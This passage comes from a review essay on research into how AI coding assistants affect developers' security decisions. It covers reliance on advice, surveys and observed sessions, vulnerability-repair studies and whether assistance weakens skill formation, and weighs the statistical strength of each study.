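| Kept a wrong answer despite right advice (under-reliance) | 8 | 6 |

These counts directly measure the gain from advice. For the emails, the gain is 14 − 3 = 11 of 102 assisted decisions, or about 11 percentage points. For the traffic, it is 14 − 5 = 9 of 48, or about 19 points.

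Under-reliance was more frequent than over-reliance in both tasks, but this does not mean that participants were too sceptical. The assistant gave right advice far more often than wrong advice, so they had more chances to reject right advice. When participants had a wrong answer and received right advice, they accepted it in 28 of 42 cases. The paper does not give the corresponding figure for wrong advice, but only about 13% of the assistant's answers in the traffic task were wrong, or roughly six of 48. If these are the cases in the table, participants abandoned a right answer almost every time the assistant was wrong.

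Participants were more likely to follow advice that sounded certain. In the email task, their odds of following a definite answer from the assistant were nearly five times their odds of following a tentative one (p = 0.026). One non-expert participant wrote that the "AI convinced me to change my mind (easily)". A confident tone is helpful only if the model is right more often when it sounds confident.

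The experiment included no professional security analysts to compare the participants with, so despite the paper's title, it does not show that assistants bridge an expertise gap. The gain was larger for traffic than for emails. Tariq and colleagues attribute this difference to the task's complexity, but the two tasks also differed in their participants and models.

### Resilience and ten assisted students

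Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, asked whether a personal trait affects who benefits from LLM assistance. They gave 21 master's students with a cybersecurity background six security tasks, including recognising phishing and ranking passwords by strength. Eleven students worked unaided, and ten could use any assistant. The researchers call the study exploratory, and it is too small to support more than tentative conclusions.

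The assisted students did better on most of the easy and medium tasks. The biggest difference was on a legitimate message that resembled phishing, which 88% of the assisted students and 18% of the unaided students judged correctly. Results on the hard tasks were mixed.

The assisted students' answers were also more alike. In one hard task, students matched four defences to four kinds of attack. All the assisted students paired keeping spare systems with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Just over half of the unaided students did so, and the rest chose one of the other three attacks. Similar answers are good when the shared answer is right, but in a company, a second developer who consults the same assistant as the first may repeat a mistake instead of catching it.

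The students also completed a six-question resilience scale, which measures how well people think they recover from stress. Resilience was strongly correlated with accuracy among the assisted students (r = 0.86), but the correlation was weaker and not significant among the unaided students (r = 0.49). Pekaric and colleagues conclude that resilient people make better use of assistants and that less resilient people are more prone to over-rely on them.

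There are three problems with this conclusion:

- The researchers did not test whether the two correlations differed. With so few people, correlations this far apart would arise about 14% of the time even if the true correlations were equal.
- The assisted students hardly differed in resilience. Possible scores range from 6 to 30, but theirs had a standard deviation of only 0.88, so the result depends on differences of a point or two.
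- The researchers did not record when the assistant gave wrong advice or who accepted it, so they inferred over-reliance instead of measuring it.

The discussion also states that resilience correlated with better performance among assisted students at every level of difficulty, but the paper's table shows no significant correlation for these students on the hard tasks, where bad advice was presumably most likely.

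### From inspecting to building

These results apply only partly to software development. An analyst tries to find out what an existing program does, while a developer usually knows what the program should do and has to choose how to build it. Developers also have source code with meaningful names, can run the program and can often ask its author. An assistant that restores lost names and recognises a standard algorithm is therefore less useful to them.

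A more important difference is that analysts know they are looking for security problems, whereas many developers in the password experiments never asked for security advice. The novices' gain in the reverse engineering experiment might therefore shrink in ordinary development, where novices may not think to ask about security.

Mistakes also have different consequences. An analyst who believes an invented vulnerability is real wastes time, but a colleague who checks the report will probably notice the mistake. A developer who accepts insecure code leaves a vulnerability in a program that still works.

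The results probably apply best to development work that involves reading code. Developers who join a project, review a colleague's change or check an agent's work have to understand code they didn't write, and this becomes a larger share of the job as agents write more code. An assistant might help a novice understand unfamiliar code much faster and still give poor answers about whether the code is secure. But the experts in the reverse engineering experiment had specialised security experience, so even for this work the results provide little evidence about experienced programmers with no security background.

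### "Have I found all vulnerabilities?"

Amburi, Espinha Gasiba and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Secure Coding*, observed 18 industry developers at a secure coding workshop in March 2025. Eleven had more than ten years of professional experience. The developers first looked for vulnerabilities in a piece of code by themselves. They could then consult an assistant based on GPT-4o-mini, revise their comments and repair the code.

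Most of the 28 usable conversations began with a request such as "Have I found all vulnerabilities?" or "Find all vulnerabilities". If the assistant wrongly says that none remain, the developer has a reason to stop searching, and if it invents another flaw, the developer may waste time on it.

Eight of the 11 more experienced developers said they finished each review in five to ten minutes, while two of the seven less experienced ones took longer than ten. Amburi and colleagues take this as a hint that experienced developers review more efficiently. But they did not report how many vulnerabilities anyone found, so the faster reviews may have been less careful. They also had no group without an assistant. Their platform recorded comments before and after the developers consulted the assistant, so a future version of the study could measure how many right and wrong comments each group changed.

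### Choosing and writing repairs

Models have become much better at proposing repairs for vulnerabilities. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports that the models' overall success at detection and repair rose from about 50% in October 2024 to 75–80% in September 2025. In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026), models working alone repaired 77% of vulnerabilities. They did worse at adding missing protections than at replacing insecure code with secure code.

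The success rate depends on how researchers check the repair. The 77% counts repairs that removed the insecure code and contained the expected secure code. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) cites a stricter 2025 benchmark that ran the original attack against the repaired program. The best of twelve models stopped the attack in only 5 of 23 cases (21.7%). The paper also cites a study in which 17 professional developers tried a security assistant on their companies' code. Only a quarter of the assistant's proposed fixes were useful without significant problems.

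In a pilot experiment by Biolo and colleagues, eight doctoral students each repaired two Python programs with GPT-4o-mini and two without it. They had 20 minutes per program and could run a set of visible tests as often as they liked. After the students submitted their repairs, the researchers ran hidden tests that used other attacks on the same weakness.

| Result | Without assistant | With assistant |
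|---|---|---|
| Passed all functional and security tests | 7 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Worked but was still insecure | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Ran out of time | 5 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The researchers had expected the assistant to produce more repairs that worked but left the vulnerability in place. The pilot found slightly fewer, but the numbers are far too small to settle the question. Participants said they knew little about the databases and vulnerabilities involved and trusted the assistant's output without much checking, but this did not make their results worse.

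Developers may also have to choose among several proposed repairs. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed people two repairs for each of four real vulnerabilities in Java programs, one written by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The analysis included 79 master's students and 14 professionals, most of whom had at least five years of experience.

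Participants preferred repairs they understood and thought preserved the program's existing behaviour. Their ratings of these two qualities predicted their choices at least as well as their belief that a repair removed the vulnerability. A clear explanation could therefore help a developer recognise a good repair, but it could also make a bad one more persuasive.

Students mentioned security in 49% of their explanations and professionals in 27%. Professionals more often mentioned good coding practice (14% against 3%). Everyone knew that both repairs had passed the relevant tests, so the professionals may have cared just as much about security but taken it for granted and compared the repairs on other grounds. The professionals' percentages are also uncertain because their 56 explanations came from only 14 people.

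After each choice, Iannone and colleagues told participants that a person had written one repair and a model the other, although models had written both. Most participants ignored this information, but the others tended to switch to the repair labelled as human. This is a form of under-reliance, but it did no harm here because the researchers had checked that all eight repairs worked. For the same reason, the experiment measures preferences and cannot show whether professionals are better than students at rejecting a bad repair.

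Biolo and colleagues plan a larger experiment to measure how secure repairs by 60 freelance developers are. They intend to use experience only to analyse how helpful participants find the assistant. Their data should also allow an estimate of whether the assistant improves the repairs of less experienced developers more than those of more experienced ones, although with 60 people only a large difference would be clear.

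## What developers say and what they are seen to do

The experiments so far measured code or answers in sessions that researchers set up. Daily work is harder to study, so researchers have mostly asked developers about it. In surveys and interviews, developers usually say they are wary of assistants' code, but researchers who watched developers work with assistants saw much less caution.

### Self-rated skill with and without an assistant

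*My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI* (Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya, 2025) surveyed 105 people between May and July 2024. About half, including students, hobbyists and freelancers, did not call themselves professional developers. Most participants used ChatGPT (89%) or GitHub Copilot (59%).

Participants rated their proficiency in writing secure code as beginner, intermediate or advanced, once for working without an assistant and once for working with one. The table shows how many chose beginner and how many chose advanced, calculated from the published percentages.

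| Experience | People | Beginner: without | Beginner: with | Advanced: without | Advanced: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student or learning | 17 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Up to 2 years | 26 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 to 5 years | 29 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 to 8 years | 16 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| 9 to 11 years | 7 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| More than 11 years | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 1 |

With an assistant, 20% of participants rated themselves higher, 24% lower and 56% the same. Novices' ratings rose slightly on average, while those of the most experienced fell sharply. Of the 17 people with nine or more years' experience, 12 called themselves advanced without an assistant, but only three did with one.

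Kudriavtseva and colleagues report that the correlation between experience and self-rated proficiency fell from 0.94 without an assistant to −0.03 with one. These seem to be correlations between the six groups' averages, because ranking those averages gives the same two values. Across the 105 individuals, the correlation falls from about 0.63 to about 0.07. That is still a large drop, but the 0.94 greatly overstates how closely people's ratings followed their experience. The researchers take the 0.94 as evidence that the ratings without an assistant were reasonably objective. Even a perfect correlation would not show that, since years of work are only a weak indicator of security knowledge.

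The three-point scale exaggerates the contrast between novices and experts. A beginner cannot move down and an advanced developer cannot move up, so even random changes would seem to help novices and harm experts. The question is also ambiguous. A developer with 15 years' experience who rarely uses assistants might answer "beginner" for writing secure code with them, without believing that assistants make the code worse.

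The experienced developers may also be right, because a weak model can make an expert's code less secure while improving a novice's. Kudriavtseva and colleagues suggest that experienced developers know more about the flaws in generated code, while novices may overestimate themselves. Nobody examined the participants' code, so the survey can't test this. Developers can misjudge even an assistant's effect on their speed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which experienced developers believed AI tools had made them faster, when they had taken 19% longer.

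The survey also asked how confident participants were in the security of generated code compared with their own. Of all participants, 43% lacked confidence, 32% were neutral and 25% were confident. Among those with at least six years' experience, 15% (five people) had no confidence at all, compared with 14% (four people) of those with three to five years and 5% (two people) of those with less. If experience made no difference, a gap this large between the most and least experienced groups would still arise by chance about a fifth of the time.

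Greater distrust was not clearly associated with more checking. Among the most experienced developers, 39% said they spent more time on security reviews when using generated code than when writing their own, compared with 47% of the least experienced. Experienced developers may already review their own code carefully, which would leave less room for an increase.

### Distrust and daily use

Earlier interviews found similar distrust. Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, interviewed 27 software professionals between July 2023 and March 2024. They averaged almost 15 years in the industry, and all had used ChatGPT. Most distrusted assistants on security, mainly because they had seen the tools make other kinds of mistakes. Participants still used assistants widely for work that affects security, such as writing code, looking for vulnerabilities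 and threat modelling. The researchers also analysed 190 Reddit posts and comments, in which many people were sceptical about the quality of generated code but very few discussed security specifically.

Almost all the professionals said they read generated code before using it. Many then ran it and fixed whatever did not work, and about half also had a colleague review it. But most were more concerned with whether the code worked than with whether it was secure, and one said they did not check security at all. Some thought the short pieces of code they generated could not cause security problems, although a single line is enough to choose MD5 for passwords.

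Many participants worried that other developers trusted assistants blindly. The interviews cannot show whether the participants were more careful themselves, and Klemmer and colleagues warn that participants may have exaggerated how much they checked.

Developers can also depend on an assistant whose output they distrust. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, August 2026) reports a survey of 119 software practitioners in 17 countries. Most said they would not be comfortable using generated code in a live system without human review, yet about half said they often consulted a language model rather than documentation or colleagues. Senior practitioners did so less than the others. Some respondents said they would wait for the assistant to come back if it were unavailable, while 35 expected little or no effect on their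 work.

De Souza Santos and colleagues describe this preference for assistants as a form of overreliance. Their use of the term covers more than accepting wrong advice, because consulting an assistant first does no harm if its answers are right. The preference could still affect security if it leaves developers without a second opinion. But the survey did not cover security, and its question about live systems was about what people would be comfortable doing, not what they had done.

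Two surveys from November 2026 asked developers more directly about checking generated code. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of generated code before running it. Another 45% said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% said they skimmed it or ran it immediately. All but one had accepted generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

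Careful reading was far more common among experienced developers. According to the published percentages, 21 of the 41 people with at least eight years of programming experience read every line, compared with 8 of the 72 with less. This is stronger evidence of a difference by experience than anything in the 2024 survey. However, senior developers may feel more pressure to say that they read everything.

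Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents. An agent may ask for permission to run a command or open a file, and these actions can do damage that never appears in the finished code. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did so, which is not significantly different. Approving one of the seven kinds this way is not necessarily careless, since some, such as accessing the internet, are fairly routine. But 21% of respondents often approved the reading of passwords or other sensitive files without close review.

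Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This suggests that awareness alone is not enough to make developers check, but it does not show that awareness makes them careless, since developers who approve more actions may also encounter more problems.

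### Fourteen sessions with Gemini

Bappy and colleagues compared what developers said with what they did shortly afterwards. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they interviewed 15 professional developers about security and assistants, then watched 14 of them code with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced. Participants chose from three tasks. Six wrote a function for updating a user's profile, six debugged a function that saved uploaded files, and four set up a new project. One participant did all three. The researchers included no explicit security requirements in the task descriptions, though for the profile task they invited participants to add any validation they thought appropriate.

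In the interviews, most of the 14 participants rated their trust in assistants between 4 and 7 out of 10, and several described vulnerabilities they had caught in generated code. One said that code "can look correct but still be insecure". Yet none mentioned security in their first prompt, even those who had just named the relevant risks.

Almost all of the 14 participants left security out of their first prompts, but the paper is inconsistent about the exact number. According to the abstract and several other passages, nobody mentioned security, but a later passage gives the number who left it out as 12. The 12 may come from a different result, the number of participants who did not find an unstated security flaw.

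The omission is more striking because the interview had just reminded participants of security. Mousavi and colleagues likewise found that few developers mentioned security to Copilot or recognised that their solutions were insecure, even though they knew security would be evaluated.

A developer who leaves security out of the first prompt may want to get the feature working before checking its security, an approach that worked fairly well in Kabanov's benchmark. It is more worrying that only two of the 14 developers caught a security problem that the task had not pointed out. The other 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still contained vulnerabilities.

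### From writing to reviewing

One of the two developers caught a flaw in Gemini's code for the profile task, in which the user's browser sends the server a user number, a display name and a short biography. The code updated the profile of whichever user number the request contained, so user 123 could change the number to 124 and edit another person's profile.

A secure program takes the user number from the session, the server's record of who is logged in, or at least checks that the two numbers match. The developer noticed immediately that this check was missing. The missing check is an example of broken access control, the most common kind of flaw that Deng and colleagues found in deployed applications.

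Bappy and colleagues argue that assistants move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it, which they describe as a shift from preventive to reactive security. A developer who writes the profile function by hand has to decide where the user number comes from, and may then ask whether the user is allowed to edit that profile. A developer who uses an assistant describes the feature and receives code in which that choice has already been made. They will consider the user's permission only if they notice during the review that a check is missing, which is hard because there is no suspicious line to read. Developers under time pressure may also cut the review short.

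This explanation is plausible and fits the sessions, since both developers found problems only after Gemini had written some code. But the study had no group that worked without an assistant, so it cannot show that anything shifted. Many participants in the earlier Android and password experiments also thought little about security while writing code by hand. For developers like them, there may have been little preventive thinking for an assistant to displace.

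Participants in Bappy and colleagues' study disagreed about how assistants had changed them. One said, "I become lazy with AI tools", and admitted to no longer reading line by line. Another said that assistants sometimes suggested something he had not thought of.

The profile task may also have made participants look less careful than they were. Its description said the request would contain a user number and did not mention a login system. Code that followed the description literally would have the flaw, and some participants may have assumed that checking who was logged in was not part of the exercise.

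### Two successes and three cohorts

Bappy and colleagues also conclude that experience cohort did not reliably predict how securely participants worked. They grouped participants by whether they entered the profession before 2022, in 2022 or 2023, or from 2024 onwards. One of the two successful developers came from the earliest cohort and the other from the middle one.

Two successes are too few to support this conclusion. Of the 14 people who coded, six were in the earliest cohort and four in each of the others. If cohort made no difference, the two successes would still fall in different cohorts 70% of the time. Even if both had fallen in the same cohort of four, the result would not have been statistically significant (p = 0.13), so no possible result could have provided good evidence that cohort mattered.

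The cohorts are also a poor measure of experience. All the participants had between one and five years' experience, so none would have counted as senior in Kudriavtseva and colleagues' survey, where that group started at six years, and none had the eight years at which careful reading became much more common in the Bangladeshi survey. Even within this range, the cohorts did not match years of experience. Of the four participants with two years' experience, two were in the earliest cohort and two in the middle one. Someone with two years' experience in late 2025 would normally have started in about 2023, so the two in the earliest cohort may have been in the wrong cohort or may have counted their years differently.

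The comparison is weaker still because participants worked on different tasks, with different flaws to find. Bappy and colleagues point out that the developer who caught the profile flaw had less experience than others who missed it. But only five other people did that task, and only three of them had more experience than she did.

The second success came when the developer, after fixing the file-upload function, asked Gemini whether there were any other security concerns. Gemini's answer included attacks that overload a service with traffic, which he admitted he had not considered. A novice could have asked the same question. Bappy and colleagues conclude that specific security knowledge and habits of checking matter more than seniority. They may well be right, but the sessions provide only one example of each.

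### How distrust and acceptance can coexist

Developers who say they distrust assistants but accept their code may be sincere. A developer can rate their general trust at 5 out of 10 and still not know which line to doubt. Bappy and colleagues found that participants trusted routine code and security-critical code to a similar degree, so their trust lacked what Lee and See call functional specificity.

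Many developers also distrust generated code mainly because it may not work, and they stop doubting it when it does. In Latif and colleagues' survey, 73% checked generated code by running it and looking at the output, while only 27% used unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. One of Bappy and colleagues' participants said, "If it runs and tests pass, I usually just commit it", meaning he adds the code to the project. The insecure profile function would pass an ordinary check like this, because a developer who edited their own profile would see the change and conclude that the function worked. To find the flaw, the developer would have to try to edit someone else's profile.

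A similar problem arises when developers review generated code by comparing it with what they asked for. This was the most common review method in Wu and colleagues' survey, used by 63% of respondents. If the request did not mention security, insecure code can still match it. A developer who left access control out of the prompt is also unlikely to check for it in the code.

Time is another obstacle. In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Sessions in Bappy and colleagues' study lasted 45 to 60 minutes, including interviews that averaged 35 minutes, which left roughly 10 to 25 minutes for coding. Some participants might have reviewed the code more thoroughly with another hour.

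Participants also had little reason to worry about the code they produced, because nobody was going to use it. One was satisfied with Gemini's output in the study but said that "in actual job life, I wouldn't be". Several participants reviewed code more strictly when it was meant for real users. Developers therefore probably look less careful in the sessions than they are at work, and more careful in interviews. However, participants had just talked about security and knew that researchers were watching, which should have made them more careful than usual.

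Records of ordinary work avoid some of these problems. Wu and colleagues cite an analysis of millions of sessions with the agent Claude Code, in which users who were more familiar with the agent more often let it act without asking for approval, but also interrupted it more often. This suggests that users who approve actions automatically are not always paying less attention, since some may watch the agent's overall progress instead of checking each step.

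*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) describes a "trust but verify" sequence in which developers treated suggestions as drafts and alternated between reviewing and changing them. They were more likely to accept suggestions when a task seemed either very familiar or very unfamiliar. A developer who knows a task well can judge a suggestion quickly, while one who knows almost nothing about it has little basis for objecting. For many developers, security is the unfamiliar part of an otherwise familiar task, so they may edit most of an assistant's code carefully and still accept its security decisions without question.

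## Whether assistance builds or weakens judgement over time

Most studies so far measured what people produced while an assistant was available, and few then tested what they could do without it. The formula for the gain from advice treats a developer's unaided ability (b) and their acceptance of good and bad advice (g and w) as fixed, but months of using an assistant could change all three. This matters most for novices. An experienced developer who delegates password storage may forget some details, but a novice who always delegates it may never learn them, and so have little basis for checking the assistant's suggestions.

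### Learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what 52 programmers learned about Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, but did not test security. All of the programmers wrote Python at least once a week, and none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without the assistant.

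The assisted group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01). The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 7 points, so the difference could be small or large. The assisted group was not significantly faster.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which is worrying because developers need that skill to check generated code. Shen and Tamkin think the unassisted group learned more because it ran into more errors and had to resolve them. The median participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the assisted group.

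Of the 52 participants, 29 had at least seven years' coding experience and only four had three years or less. They were novices only in Trio, although InfoQ (2026) described them as "mostly junior". The unassisted group scored higher at every level of experience, so the loss is probably not confined to beginners. However, the least experienced category was too small to show whether beginners lose more.

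In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 55 students three tasks in C and either ChatGPT-4.5 or ordinary web search. Most of the students had two years' programming experience or less. Those with ChatGPT scored higher on the tasks (89% against 69%) but remembered less when tested immediately afterwards (41% against 53%) and again 48 hours later (39% against 52%).

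Some of the memory questions were about details of the students' own solutions, including one that required them to recall a line of their code. People probably remember code better if they wrote it themselves, so the gap may overstate the difference in general programming knowledge. The ChatGPT group also spent an average of 16 minutes on the tasks, compared with 24 for the others. Less practice may explain part of the loss, but saving time is one of the main reasons to use an assistant.

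### Explanations and finished answers

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the assisted participants and sorted 24 of them into six groups by how they used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
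| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, and the 12 in the last three averaged 33%. The unassisted group averaged roughly 66%, judging by its lead over the whole assisted group, so people who asked for explanations seem to have learned about as much as people without an assistant.

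However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so the table does not show that asking for explanations caused the better scores. Participants who found Trio easy may have needed to ask only a few questions about concepts, while those who struggled may have kept asking the assistant to fix their code. The slowest group also had the lowest scores, which fits this explanation.

### Carry-over from assisted phishing checks

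Tariq and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion from their experiment on judging emails and network traffic. They report that people who used the assistant first did better on later unaided tasks, and suggest that assistants could help train people in security. Only the phishing email task can support this conclusion, because everyone in the network traffic task worked alone first.

In the phishing task, each person judged six emails, with the assistant available for either the first three or the last three. Scores tended to rise over the six emails in both groups, including the one that lost the assistant halfway through. But nobody judged all six emails alone, so the improvement could have come from practice, or from later emails that happened to be easier. The study reports no significance test for the improvement. On the last three emails, people using the assistant still did better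 than those who had used it earlier and were now working alone.

The carry-over, if real, is consistent with the Trio trial because the tasks and the feedback were different. Someone who learns to distrust a strange link in one email can apply the lesson to the next, but a programmer can run correct Trio code without understanding why it works. People in the phishing task gave their own answer before consulting the assistant, and 98% of its responses pointed to specific parts of the email, so they could see what they had missed. Programmers in the Trio trial got much of their feedback from errors, many of which the assistant removed.

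Larger trials also have conflicting results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a single study session without an assistant raised students' test scores, and access to an assistant made that gain roughly a quarter larger. A smaller benefit remained a week later. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the benefit was concentrated among students who asked for explanations, and those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it. The same review describes trials with 1,222 participants in which assistance harmed later unaided performance, mainly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

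How people used the assistant is therefore a plausible reason for the conflict, but in these trials, too, they chose this themselves. Experiments that vary what the assistant does would give better evidence. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) cites a large experiment in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did worse on unaided exams than students with no access. It also cites evidence that a tutor designed for teaching can reduce this harm. A novice who first decides how to store a password and then asks an assistant to criticise the decision might likewise learn more than one who asks for a finished registration form. Nobody appears to have tested this with security decisions.

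### Security training for twelve developers

Employers can also teach security directly. In *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development* (Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026), 12 developers used GPT-5.2 to build the server side of a user-management system in Java, with features such as registration, login and password reset. They then received training on where in a system different protections belong and how to state security requirements in a prompt. After the training, they built a comparable system from the same starting point, again using GPT-5.2.

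Two of the researchers reviewed all the code and found 162 weaknesses in the code from before training and 111 in the code from after it, a fall of 31.5%. Critical weaknesses fell from 24 to 5. On a score that gives more weight to severe weaknesses, nine developers improved, two stayed the same and one got worse (p = 0.006). After training, the average system still had more than nine weaknesses.

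Kharma and colleagues also compared six junior developers (up to five years' professional experience) with six senior ones. The totals in the first row are calculated from the published averages.

| | Junior: before | Junior: after | Senior: before | Senior: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weaknesses | 86 | 49 | 76 | 62 |
| Critical weaknesses | 13 | 4 | 11 | 1 |

The junior developers removed many more weaknesses overall, but the senior developers removed slightly more of the critical ones. Neither pattern is good evidence of an interaction effect, because none of the tests comparing the two groups' improvements was significant. With six people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of nearly two standard deviations or more.

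The main limitation is that every developer received the training, and they might have improved without it because they were building their second user-management system with the same model. Half of them did one set of tasks first and half did the other, which controls for one set being easier but not for practice. Kharma and colleagues argue that the improvement was too large and consistent for practice to explain all of it, but they had no untrained group with which to measure the effect of practice.

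The kinds of weakness that declined are better evidence that the training helped. Failures to check what a user is allowed to do fell from 30 to 14, and login and password-recovery weaknesses fell from 47 to 26, both of which the training had emphasised. Weaknesses in encryption and the handling of secrets hardly changed (16 to 15), and those involving sessions and browser requests stayed at eight. Practice alone would probably have reduced all four kinds more evenly, though the smaller counts are unreliable. A convincing test would randomly assign half the developers to do unrelated work instead of the training between the two systems.

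Better code after training also does not show better judgement, because developers used the new prompting method during the second task and may have been following a checklist. The training may mainly have raised the chance that a developer asks for security (a in the earlier formula). That would be useful at work, but it might not help a developer notice a flaw in code that someone else had requested.

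### Courses in secure coding

Classroom studies have larger samples and run longer, but no study appears to have followed developers for months and then tested their security decisions without an assistant. Tompkins and colleagues came closest in duration, following 309 students through a 15-week cybersecurity course with a tutor based on GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to guide students with questions. Students asked directly for a solution in only 3.5% of their 142,526 messages.

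In longer conversations, students who arrived with focused questions completed 91% of the exercises, compared with 88% for those who mostly pasted in code and errors for the tutor to interpret. The gap grew to 14 percentage points in the most advanced part of the course. But once the researchers allowed for differences between students, the gap was not statistically significant in any of the course's nine parts. Students had access to the tutor while solving the exercises, so completion rates do not measure what they could do alone.

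*Exploring the Role of Security Experience and ChatGPT Usage Strategies* (Ferrari, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 26 cybersecurity master's students used ChatGPT to repair a vulnerable web application. Each additional way of using it, such as debugging or exploring alternatives, was associated with about three more points out of 100 on the assignment. Harder-working students may have both tried more uses and earned better grades. Prior security knowledge made no clear difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial one.

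A classroom simulation suggests that background knowledge may affect who learns. In *EduSOC* (2026), 50 students handled security incidents alongside AI responders, and their average knowledge score rose from 6.5 to 7.4 out of 10. The 19 postgraduate security students gained almost two points, while the other 31 gained about 0.2. However, the security students started with lower scores, which left them more room to improve, and the study had no comparison group without AI responders.

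Two other study designs could help show whether assistance builds or weakens judgement. In *Aware but Unprepared* (2025), researchers gave students an assistant that suggested insecure code, sent each student a report explaining the vulnerabilities, and then asked again how much they trusted such tools. A second batch of suggestions would have shown whether the students had become better at telling good ones from bad. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which programming students received brief instruction in using assistants to learn, then took a paper test without AI tools about six weeks later. A secure coding course could use a similar delayed test.

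### The argument about lost expertise

Some researchers and developers fear that novices who delegate their work to assistants will never become competent reviewers. The argument has four premises: novices delegate, delegating stops them from learning, they will not learn code review by other means, and software companies will still need people who can do it.

Novices do hand over some of the work. Bergh and Vassar's students regarded 45% of their submitted code as their own when they had ChatGPT, and 81% when they had web search. But people who use an assistant do not necessarily stop thinking. In the Trio trial, 21 of the 25 assisted participants with recordings asked for at least one explanation, and the other four asked only for code. Those participants were mostly experienced, however, and novices with a deadline may ask for fewer explanations. They may also ask how the code works without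 ever asking about its security.

There is fairly good evidence that people learn less when they delegate. Besides the two programming experiments, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, students did worse in supervised tests on the kinds of maths problem it could easily solve. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) provides weaker evidence. People with cheap access to AI help on logic puzzles later improved less than people with none, but a standard two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.2.

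The best reply to this evidence is that writing code unaided never taught most developers much about security. Years of programming poorly predicted who noticed vulnerabilities or protected passwords, so novices who delegate may not be missing many security lessons. This is a good reason to doubt that assistants are destroying security knowledge, but it is not a complete reply. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that people who cannot read, write and debug code cannot find subtle defects in what an assistant produces. Ordinary programming does teach those skills, and the assisted group in the Trio trial fell furthest behind in debugging.

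Novices might still learn to review code in other ways. One developer whom Bappy and colleagues interviewed kept up with common vulnerabilities through blogs and hacking exercises, and said this helped him recognise them in generated code. *Beyond AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a master's course in which students find flaws in code they did not write, compare possible repairs and justify their choice. Such a course could teach review more directly than years of routine programming do, but the proposal is not evidence that it would work.

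Courses may not replace experience at work. A senior engineer in *From Junior to Senior* (2026) advised beginners to risk making messes "because you learn from creating those messes". Practitioners quoted in *Coding With AI* (2025) worry that assistants are taking over the small functions that beginners used to practise on. There may also be fewer beginners. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites payroll data in which employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew. These figures do not show that assistants caused the fall, but people without jobs have fewer chances to learn from colleagues.

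How much lost expertise would matter depends on how good assistants become. In the earlier constructed example, the better model almost closed the gap between a novice who accepted everything and a selective expert. If assistants reach that level on every kind of flaw, companies will need far fewer expert reviewers for routine decisions. But the models in Veracode's latest test still seldom prevented cross-site scripting or log injection, so a company that stops training reviewers now is relying on progress that has barely begun for those flaws.
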